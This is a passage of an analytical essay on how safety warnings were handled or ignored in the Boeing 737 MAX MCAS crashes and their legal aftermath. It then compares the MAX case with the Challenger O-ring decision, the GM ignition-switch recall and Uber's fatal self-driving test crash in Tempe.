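*Supreme Court rejects Boeing's appeal to 737 MAX suit* (Tyree, 2026) reports that the FAA also predicted that MCAS, if left unchanged, could cause 15 crashes over 30 years. The FAA's analysis, dated 3 December 2018, assumed that the fleet would eventually number about 4,800 aircraft. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee, told a hearing in 2019 that it also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and deal with the alarms and repeated MCAS activations within 10 seconds.

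The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software, because it expected few of the predicted crashes to happen before the software was ready, when most of the 4,800 aircraft had not yet been built. Fifteen crashes in 30 years is roughly one every two years for the full fleet. Fewer than 400 aircraft were flying in early 2019, so at the same rate per aircraft, a crash could be expected about once in 25 years. The chance of a crash within 14 weeks of the analysis would have been around 1 percent, but the second crash came 14 weeks after it.

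An event with a 1 percent chance can happen, so the crash does not prove the forecast wrong. But existing evidence already cast doubt on the assumption about pilots. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond, and Boeing had no record of sharing that result with the FAA. The FAA did weigh the danger, which had not happened at the June 2016 meeting, but it did so without the test result, which others had known about for six years.

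The FAA was also still receiving misleading information. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing admitted that after the crash, its new chief technical pilot for the MAX falsely claimed to an FAA employee to have been previously unaware that MCAS worked at low speed. The pilot also caused Boeing to give the FAA a misleading presentation about why MCAS was missing from the training documents.

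### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and the grounding

On 10 March 2019, the left AOA sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The stick shaker started, and MCAS pushed the nose down after the pilots retracted the flaps. The pilots knew about the directive and cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They then had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, but they had kept the engines at take-off thrust, and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off. All 157 people on board died.

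Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, but they disagreed about why the sensor failed and about the crew's role. In their final report of December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. It also complained that the Ethiopian report said too little about the crew. In the NTSB's view, pilots who managed the thrust and followed the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. The French accident investigation agency made similar criticisms.

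Both sides had something at stake, since the airline belongs to the Ethiopian state and the NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft. Conditions at the factory, which Pierson had warned about, contributed to the second crash if poor wiring disabled the sensor, but not if a bird strike did. Either way, a single broken sensor was enough to start the sequence, a possibility the engineer had raised in the December 2015 email.

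China grounded the MAX the next day and European regulators followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and lifted the order 20 months later, in November 2020. The new MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It moves the stabilizer only once for each high reading, and pilots can overpower it with the control column. Boeing had already given its refuelling tanker much the same protections. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

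### Certification reform and the door plug

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and about later changes to it. The FAA has to approve ARs, and managers who interfere with them face civil penalties. The Act also protects whistleblowers at manufacturers and calls for new research into how pilots respond to alerts. Two years later Congress gave Boeing more time to certify the remaining versions of the MAX under the older rules on cockpit alerts. In return it required an additional, computed source of AOA data, an idea similar to the synthetic airspeed indicator that managers had rejected in 2013.

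It is less clear whether the penalties can change behaviour. In the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022), the agency and Boeing resolved two earlier enforcement cases and agreed on how to handle future interference by Boeing managers. The FAA had proposed a penalty of $184,522 in one case, far less than Boeing would have owed Southwest if the MAX had needed simulator training.

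The Act also created an expert panel to examine Boeing's delegated certification work. The panel reported in February 2024, after surveys and more than 250 interviews. It credited Boeing with reorganising the unit so that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against ARs, but found that some opportunities remained, including over pay. It described a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff about safety culture. Employees were unsure which of several reporting systems to use and what happened to a report afterwards. The panel's evidence was about the system as a whole, and it did not trace individual concerns to see whether each had changed anything.

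On 5 January 2024, before the panel had published, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Renton had opened the plug to repair nearby rivets and had not put back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the plug. Boeing had failed to build this aircraft as designed, whereas with MCAS it had followed the design and the design itself was dangerous. A fault in one aircraft's assembly is also weak evidence about whether Boeing had improved its design reviews.

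The Department of Justice later set out what Boeing had known about problems in its factories between 2021 and 2023, and how it had responded. Boeing's own risk assessments had found that out-of-sequence work, the problem Pierson had described, could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft, but senior executives still prioritized moving aircraft through the factories. Boeing had received numerous reports of employees breaking its rules on recording removed parts, and the FAA had taken formal or informal action over those rules many times since 2019. Hundreds more reports concerned "stamping", in which employees certify that they have completed a step. Boeing responded with training and messages to staff but did not sufficiently test whether they worked. In April 2024 it disclosed that workers at its 787 plant in South Carolina had stamped steps they had not completed.

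These are the prosecutors' conclusions, and Boeing did not adopt them when it signed the agreement. If they are right, Boeing had become better at reporting problems since 2018 and somewhat better at judging the reports, but had not improved at the later steps. Employees filed the reports and analysts identified the risk, but too little changed on the factory floor.

### The criminal case against Boeing

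On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge if Boeing met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty, $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families, a total of just over $2.5 billion.

The crime concerned pilot training. One group at the FAA decides whether an aircraft is airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decides how much training its pilots need. Boeing told the first group, but not the second, that it had extended MCAS to low speeds. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had discovered the change by November 2016 and hidden it from the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

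The chief technical pilot made the discovery in a simulator session on 15 November 2016. In an internal chat, the pilot told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant in the sim on me" and "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it had not been a lie, because nobody had told them. Boeing admitted that the deception started at this point. A week later the pilot asked the FAA to delete a mention of MCAS from its draft training report, saying MCAS was outside the normal operating envelope, and asked again in January 2017. The FAA agreed. The report it published in July specified Level B training and did not mention MCAS.

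The charge therefore did not cover the use of one sensor, the engineers' unanswered questions or the hazard class, and Boeing did not admit to causing the crashes. The criminal case came closest to attributing them to the company in an order of October 2022, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes in its case summary, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" relatives of the dead, which made them crime victims with a legal right to be consulted.

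In 2021 the Department decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor. According to the legal analysis website JD Supra, the Department reasoned that the misconduct was not pervasive, involved few employees and was not facilitated by senior management. On that view, the fault lay mainly with the two pilots.

Forkner, who was chief technical pilot until 2018, was the only individual prosecutors charged over the MAX. They accused him of misleading the FAA and thereby defrauding Boeing's airline customers, who had paid for the aircraft without knowing about MCAS. In March 2022, a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of all four counts of wire fraud that had reached trial, which means that prosecutors did not prove those counts beyond reasonable doubt. The jury did not have to decide who was responsible for the design, and its verdict did not undo Boeing's admissions, which bound the company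 but not Forkner.

### The rejected plea and the dismissal

The three-year term of the 2021 agreement was due to end two days after the door plug blew out. In May 2024 the Department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud compliance programme to manufacturing and quality. No court has tried that finding. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge, serve probation and accept an independent monitor.

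Judge O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that he was also concerned that diversity policies at Boeing and in the government might have made race a factor in the choice. He did not rule on Boeing's guilt.

Instead of going to trial or negotiating a new plea, the Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing on 29 May 2025 and asked the court to dismiss the charge. Boeing again admitted the conspiracy, but it would have no conviction. News reports and court papers put the cost at $1.1 billion, and the sum has three parts:

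| Part of the 2025 agreement | Amount |
|---|---|
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million |
| Further compensation for the families | $444.5 million |
| Spending on Boeing's own compliance, quality and safety programmes | at least $455 million |

The largest part is money that Boeing spends on itself, and spending since July 2024 counts towards it. The families' share is about $1.28 million for each person who died, and it does not prevent them from suing. The new penalty and the one paid in 2021 total $487.2 million, twice the $243.6 million Boeing saved on simulator training through the deception. The Department described this total as the maximum fine. The agreement protects Boeing, but no individual, from prosecution over the conduct the company admitted.

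O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 but disagreed with it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he wrote that the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability". The Department had once insisted on an independent monitor because Boeing could not reform itself, but the deal would let Boeing choose its own consultant. O'Connor also called the Department's supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession.

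The Department had cited Forkner's acquittal as evidence of that risk. O'Connor answered that Forkner's main defence had been that he was a scapegoat for a failure of corporate culture, and that this fitted the case against Boeing. That is a fair point about the verdict, because a jury could acquit a pilot and still convict the company. But the facts Boeing admitted mostly concern what two pilots knew and wrote, and include very little about the managers above them. A trial of Boeing might have revealed more about those managers.

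None of these objections gave Judge O'Connor the power to refuse the dismissal. Under binding precedent, a judge must presume that prosecutors act in good faith and may not replace their view of the public interest with another. A judge can refuse in cases such as when a prosecutor has taken a bribe or wants to harass the defendant. O'Connor had to grant the dismissal even though in 2023 he had called Boeing's offence possibly "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history" (Shepardson, *U.S. judge approves White House decision to drop Boeing criminal case*).

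Thirty-one families appealed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the hearing in February. A lawyer for more than 60 other families had told O'Connor that the Department had consulted them reasonably. Three Fifth Circuit judges refused the petitions on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). They held that the Department had consulted the appealing families adequately about the 2025 agreement and had not misled them. They also held that the complaint about the 2021 agreement was moot, because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement. The families' main complaint was that dropping the case was against the public interest, but the judges held that the law on victims' rights gave them no jurisdiction to consider it.

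Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, criticised the outcome in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In 2023 he had asked the same court to remedy the Department's failure to consult the families before the 2021 agreement, a failure O'Connor had found unlawful. The court said then that the request was premature, but by 2026 it was too late, and the judges left open whether a court can ever set aside such an agreement. In May the court declined to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The Department can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement during its term.

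### Damages for the families

Boeing settled the great majority of the families' civil claims on undisclosed terms. Three families of people who died on the Ethiopian flight took their claims to a jury verdict:

| Verdict | Person who died | Award |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Shikha Garg, a United Nations environmental worker | more than $28 million |
| May 2026 | Samya Stumo, aged 24, who worked for a health nonprofit | $49.5 million |
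| August 2026 | Mick Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme | $29 million |

Boeing did not contest responsibility in these cases. Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard the company admit in open court to "100% responsibility" for the crash (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Her lawyer said she wanted a jury's judgment, not money directly from Boeing (BSS, 2026, *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family*). She is also the first person named in the appeal in the criminal case.

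The admission was important to the families, but it also narrowed the trials. With liability settled, the jurors had only to put a value on the loss, not decide which engineers or managers were at fault. In Stumo's case, they awarded $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the family's loss of her companionship and $12 million for their grief, according to Reuters reporter David Shepardson. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct, might have required evidence about who was at fault. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family* (2026) reported that the court had dismissed the family's punitive claims against Boeing executives and suppliers, and that the family intended to appeal.

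Families of the Lion Air victims had less access to juries because the aircraft crashed at sea, and a US law more than a century old governs deaths on the high seas. *Justices Won't Hear Lion Air Family's Boeing Jury Trial Bid* (Chiem, 2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined in April 2025 to hear one family's challenge to that law. The Court did not rule on Boeing's conduct. In 2026 it also turned down an appeal by Boeing, which allowed the Southwest pilots' union to continue a suit over wages its members lost during the grounding. No court has yet decided the merits of that claim, which Tyree describes.

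### Directors and investors

Shareholders have tried to hold Boeing's directors personally responsible. In Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, they can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith rather than carelessly, for example by making no real effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk.

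In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed such a claim over the crashes to proceed. The shareholders alleged that before the first crash the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly and had no system for bringing employees' safety complaints to its attention. If so, a concern like the one about a single sensor could not have reached the directors by any established route. At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true and decide whether they would amount to bad faith. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and admitted no wrongdoing.

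In August 2026, the same court dismissed a second derivative suit, over the manufacturing problems that led to the door-plug blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. The dismissal ends that claim against the directors and officers, but it does not mean the court found that the factory was well run.

Investors also sued Boeing itself, alleging that it had overstated its commitment to safety before the blowout. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on procedural grounds that they could not proceed as a class. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* explains that neither the investors nor the lower court had met the standards the Supreme Court set for class actions in 2013. The courts have not yet decided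 whether Boeing misled its investors about safety.

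## Three other cases: Challenger, the General Motors ignition switch and Uber's test car

Safety concerns also failed to prevent deaths at NASA in 1986, at General Motors in the 2000s and at Uber in 2018, but the five steps broke down at a different point each time. Managers at a NASA contractor listened to their engineers and overruled them. General Motors treated a dangerous fault as an inconvenience to customers, and nobody took charge of fixing it. Uber had no good way to handle a manager's warning about its self-driving test cars, whose software dealt poorly with pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

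### Challenger and the O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, concluded that hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters and damaged the main fuel tank.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber O-rings. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joint and opened a gap, which reached its full width in about 0.6 seconds. The rings had to seal the gap before hot gas could burn past them, but cold rubber regains its shape slowly. In bench tests that Thiokol reported in June 1985, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F (24°C), the ring lost contact for 2.4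 seconds. At 50°F (10°C), it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters, and some of its engineers had objected to the joint years earlier. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but a test in 1977 showed that pressure opened it. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had bent. It reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that it had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle, but the shuttle kept flying with the same joint.

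On a flight in April 1985, the first ring in a booster's nozzle joint never sealed, and gas burned part of the second. On 31 July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, sent a memo to Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. Boisjoly wrote that Thiokol had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying without fear of failure while it studied the problem. He warned that the same damage could occur in a field joint, one of the joints that crews assembled at the launch site. If it did, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the seal held, and a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to work on the problem full-time.

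According to Boisjoly's own account, published by the Online Ethics Center, his boss stamped the memo "company private", but Thiokol formed a team in response, which first met on 15 August. The team struggled to get help from the rest of the company. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with "HELP!" and wrote that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work.

NASA's procedures for tracking the problem also failed. After the April damage, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which barred further flights until somebody solved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the shuttle programme's senior managers did not know it existed. In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close old items in its problem-tracking system. Brian Russell of Thiokol asked to close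 the O-ring item, although nobody had fixed the rings. He later told the Commission he did this "because I was asked to do it". The system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this entry was an error.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F (−6°C) overnight. That evening, according to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's engineers in Utah explained their concerns by telephone and fax to NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had passed the first ring and turned the grease behind it jet black. Lund recommended that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F.

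Someone on the line pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much less of it, but when asked to quantify the concern, he said he could not. Better evidence was available. The participants compared only the flights with damaged rings, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Commission later added the flights without damage:

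| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to O-rings in field joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had made this comparison, so the engineers argued mainly from one badly blackened joint instead of all 24 flights. The comparison could not predict what would happen at 28°F, the estimated temperature of the joint that failed, but it was a strong reason not to launch at a lower temperature than on earlier flights.

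George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, though he added that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again with photographs and a sketch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said management had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers agreed to recommend launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the line spoke.

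The four managers had technical arguments. Tests had shown that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than twice the worst erosion in any field joint, and the managers believed the second ring would seal if the first did not. But those tests addressed erosion, and the engineers were worried about how slowly a cold ring would move. Marshall had also decided in 1982 that it could not rely on the second ring.

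Lund gave the Commission another explanation for changing his mind. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, and Thiokol had very little below 53°F. When a contractor has to prove that a launch is safe, missing data is enough to stop it. Lund had recommended against launching because the effects of greater cold were unknown, but that was no longer a sufficient reason once Thiokol had to prove that the launch was dangerous.

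It is hard to call this a reasoned rejection, because by the standard Lund described, only proof that the seal would fail could have stopped the launch, and nobody could have produced that overnight. Still, Hardy had said he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so a firm refusal by the company would probably have stopped it. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer", though Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Boisjoly accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide.

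### Normalization of deviance

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on poor communication. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about that evening's argument, because Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his own level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission found that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but did not tell senior officials or act promptly themselves.

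The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had gone wrong by following normal procedures, not by knowingly gambling with lives or breaking NASA's rules. She called the process the normalization of deviance. A group finds that something is not performing as expected, examines it, decides that the risk is acceptable, and comes to regard the problem as normal. When something slightly worse happens, the group compares it with the new normal rather than the original expectation. Each step seems reasonable to the people taking it, even if the whole sequence looks reckless to an outsider.

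The history of the O-rings fits this description. The designers had expected no erosion. After a flight in 1981 eroded a ring by 0.053 inches, engineers calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most and found that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing. Erosion within those limits became an expected result, and NASA stopped logging it as an anomaly. On a flight in April 1985, erosion reached 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Engineers blamed a leak test that had used too little air pressure to reveal a faulty seal, and NASA adopted a higher pressure. But higher test pressures blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. O-rings in the nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights after tests at the lowest pressure and on 88 percent after tests at the highest.

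The Commission had also seen much of this. One of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette, because each flight that survived made the next seem safer. The two accounts differ more over causes, and so over remedies. If managers kept bad news from their superiors, NASA needed better ways to get information to senior officials. But if everyone had learned to see the damage as acceptable, those officials would have received the same reassuring interpretation along with the facts.

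There is evidence for both. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters did not stop the flights. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that some test results had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal conditions. This supports Vaughan's theory, but the theory is less helpful for the last evening, when Thiokol's engineers no longer considered the risk normal and said so. A direct line to the launch director might have worked then, although Thomas already knew the outcome when he said he would have stopped the launch.

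After Challenger, NASA successfully redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters, but it handled an ambiguous warning in much the same way in 2003, when it lost another shuttle, Columbia. During the launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers tried three times to get images of the wing from the military or other sources, but managers turned down or cancelled the requests. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had again had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, this time without the images that might have proved it.

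### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars because the key could slip from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM had known since 2004 that keys could slip. It asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*).

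The switch was too easy to turn. McSwain Engineering (2014) found that moving the key out of "run" took 9.24 newton-centimetres of torque in a 2005 Cobalt, and 17.57 with a later replacement switch. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn off the engine.

GM's engineers knew that the cars stalled but did not regard this as a safety problem. GM Authority (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that they saw it as a matter of "customer convenience", because they did not understand that the airbags stopped working when the key left "run". A company has to fix a safety defect, but treating the stalls as an inconvenience let GM ask whether a repair was worth the money. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in April 2014, one member read out GM's conclusion that none of the proposed solutions was "an acceptable business case". The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused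 To Operate* (2014), an analysis of GM's engineering documents, put the cost of a better switch at under a dollar per car, plus new tooling.

Ignorance about the airbags does not fully explain the mistake. A driver who suddenly loses the engine and much of the help with steering and braking is in danger even if the airbags work. GM had also recognised that stalling could be a safety defect. In May 2004 its recall committees approved a safety recall of two other models because they could stall, according to the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. The group adds that GM approved the recall only after a long dispute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, so engineers elsewhere in the company may not have shared the regulator's view. But MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that some staff avoided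 "stall" in a notice to dealers because it was a "hot" word.

In February 2005 GM told dealers that drivers could turn off the ignition by accident and should take unnecessary items off their key rings. By March, engineers were ready to present solutions to two committees that reviewed changes to cars already in production. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, found that the presentation for one committee listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), from NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes him as saying that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that it was very hard to identify anyone who had made a decision.

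GM employees had names for this behaviour. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody carried out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible. Committees make such evasion easy, because each member can truthfully say that the group discussed the problem. The engineers had reported the fault and their colleagues had discussed it, but nobody was clearly responsible for the next step.

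In 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer who had approved the original switch, eventually authorised a stronger version but kept the old part number. The new switch protected buyers of new cars, but the old one remained in cars already on the road. Keeping the part number also hid the cause of the problem. Investigators could see that airbag failures changed sharply around the 2008 model year, but GM's records listed the same switch before and after, so the switch did not appear to explain the difference. With a new part number, they would have known to look at the switch. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* notes that an earlier change to the switch, to help cars start in cold weather, did receive a new number.

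DeGiorgio later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch. But Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a handful of engineers in other departments had been copied on emails about the new part and apparently did not realise what it meant.

People outside GM were the first to connect the switch to the airbag failures. A state trooper investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenage girls found the key in the "accessory" position and the airbags uninflated. He found GM's notice to dealers and concluded that the switch had disabled the airbags. MPR News reports that GM had a copy of his report in its files by 2007. A GM investigation dragged on until 2013, when an expert working for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt took two switches apart and compared them. GM then took another ten months to issue the recall. NHTSA had also missed the defect, according to the House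 Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014).

In the early years, the problem was partly ignorance, since the engineers who knew about the stalling did not know about the airbags. As evidence accumulated, a gap opened between what staff knew and what the company did. By 2011, GM staff knew that the switch might be responsible, and the company's outside lawyers had warned that it could face punitive damages for doing nothing, but the investigation still made little progress.

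GM dismissed 15 employees and disciplined five more. Valukas's report, which GM had commissioned, found no conspiracy or cover-up, but members of Congress were not satisfied with it. At a June 2014 hearing, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Diana DeGette complained that the report named no senior leader as responsible and did not fully explain why GM had not treated stalling as a safety issue. A compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, and prosecutors charged no individual.

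### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors and software. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to monitor it and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

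| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her |
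| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. It can no longer steer around her, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. The car starts to slow gradually and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The sensors first detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, far enough to stop comfortably. The software did not predict that she would cross the car's path, for two reasons. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it could not recognise that she was moving steadily across the road. It also made no allowance for pedestrians outside crossings.

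Uber had added the one-second delay because its software often detected dangers that did not exist, and the car might otherwise have braked hard for no reason. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash when the delay ended, the car slowed only gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Hard braking from the moment the delay began could have cut the speed to below 20, ignoring the fraction of a second that brakes take to reach full force. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. In simulations by Volvo, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

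This left Vasquez as the main safeguard, and she was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its managers could review video of the operators but rarely did so.

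Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck group, emailed executives and lawyers about the test cars. He warned that the cars were routinely having accidents and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He wrote that some operators did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained, and recommended putting two people in each car. The technology publication *The Information* made the email public in December 2018.

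Uber could have paused testing while it looked into Miller's warning, even though five days was a short time to reorganise a test programme and he did not predict the particular fault that killed Herzberg. It suspended its tests almost immediately after the crash. The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager, so it was not clear who should have judged Miller's concern or had the authority to act on it. The system made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. If nobody at Uber had thought of this, they had failed to recognise a reason for concern, and better reporting would not have helped.

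Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez's conduct was a serious failure, but Uber made the decisions about the delay, the second operator and the software.

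### How MCAS compares

Boeing's handling of MCAS resembles Challenger in that a group discussed the danger and dismissed it. Both groups relied on a doubtful backup. Participants in the June 2016 meeting relied on pilots, although a simulator test had already cast doubt on them, and Thiokol's managers relied on a second O-ring that Marshall no longer trusted. But Thiokol's engineers had plainly recommended against launching, and everyone at the teleconference knew it. Boeing's engineers asked questions, but the surviving records do not show any of them insisting on a second sensor, so it is harder to say that Boeing overruled them. Normalization of deviance also fits the design of MCAS poorly, because Boeing settled on one sensor before the MAX had carried any passengers, whereas the O-rings had come back burned from flight after flight.

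At Boeing, as at GM, much depended on how a fault was classified. Because Boeing classified an MCAS failure as "major", it did not have to run tests that might have shown the failure was worse. GM could reject repairs on cost because it classified a stall as an inconvenience. Both companies also obscured a change by keeping an old label. GM kept the old part number, and Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. But GM's hidden change made the part safer, while Boeing's 2016 redesign made MCAS more dangerous. Boeing had also recorded a catastrophic result in its own documents, while GM's engineers did not at first know what happened to the airbags. Two named managers approved the MCAS redesign, but it is hard to say who at GM decided to leave the switch alone.

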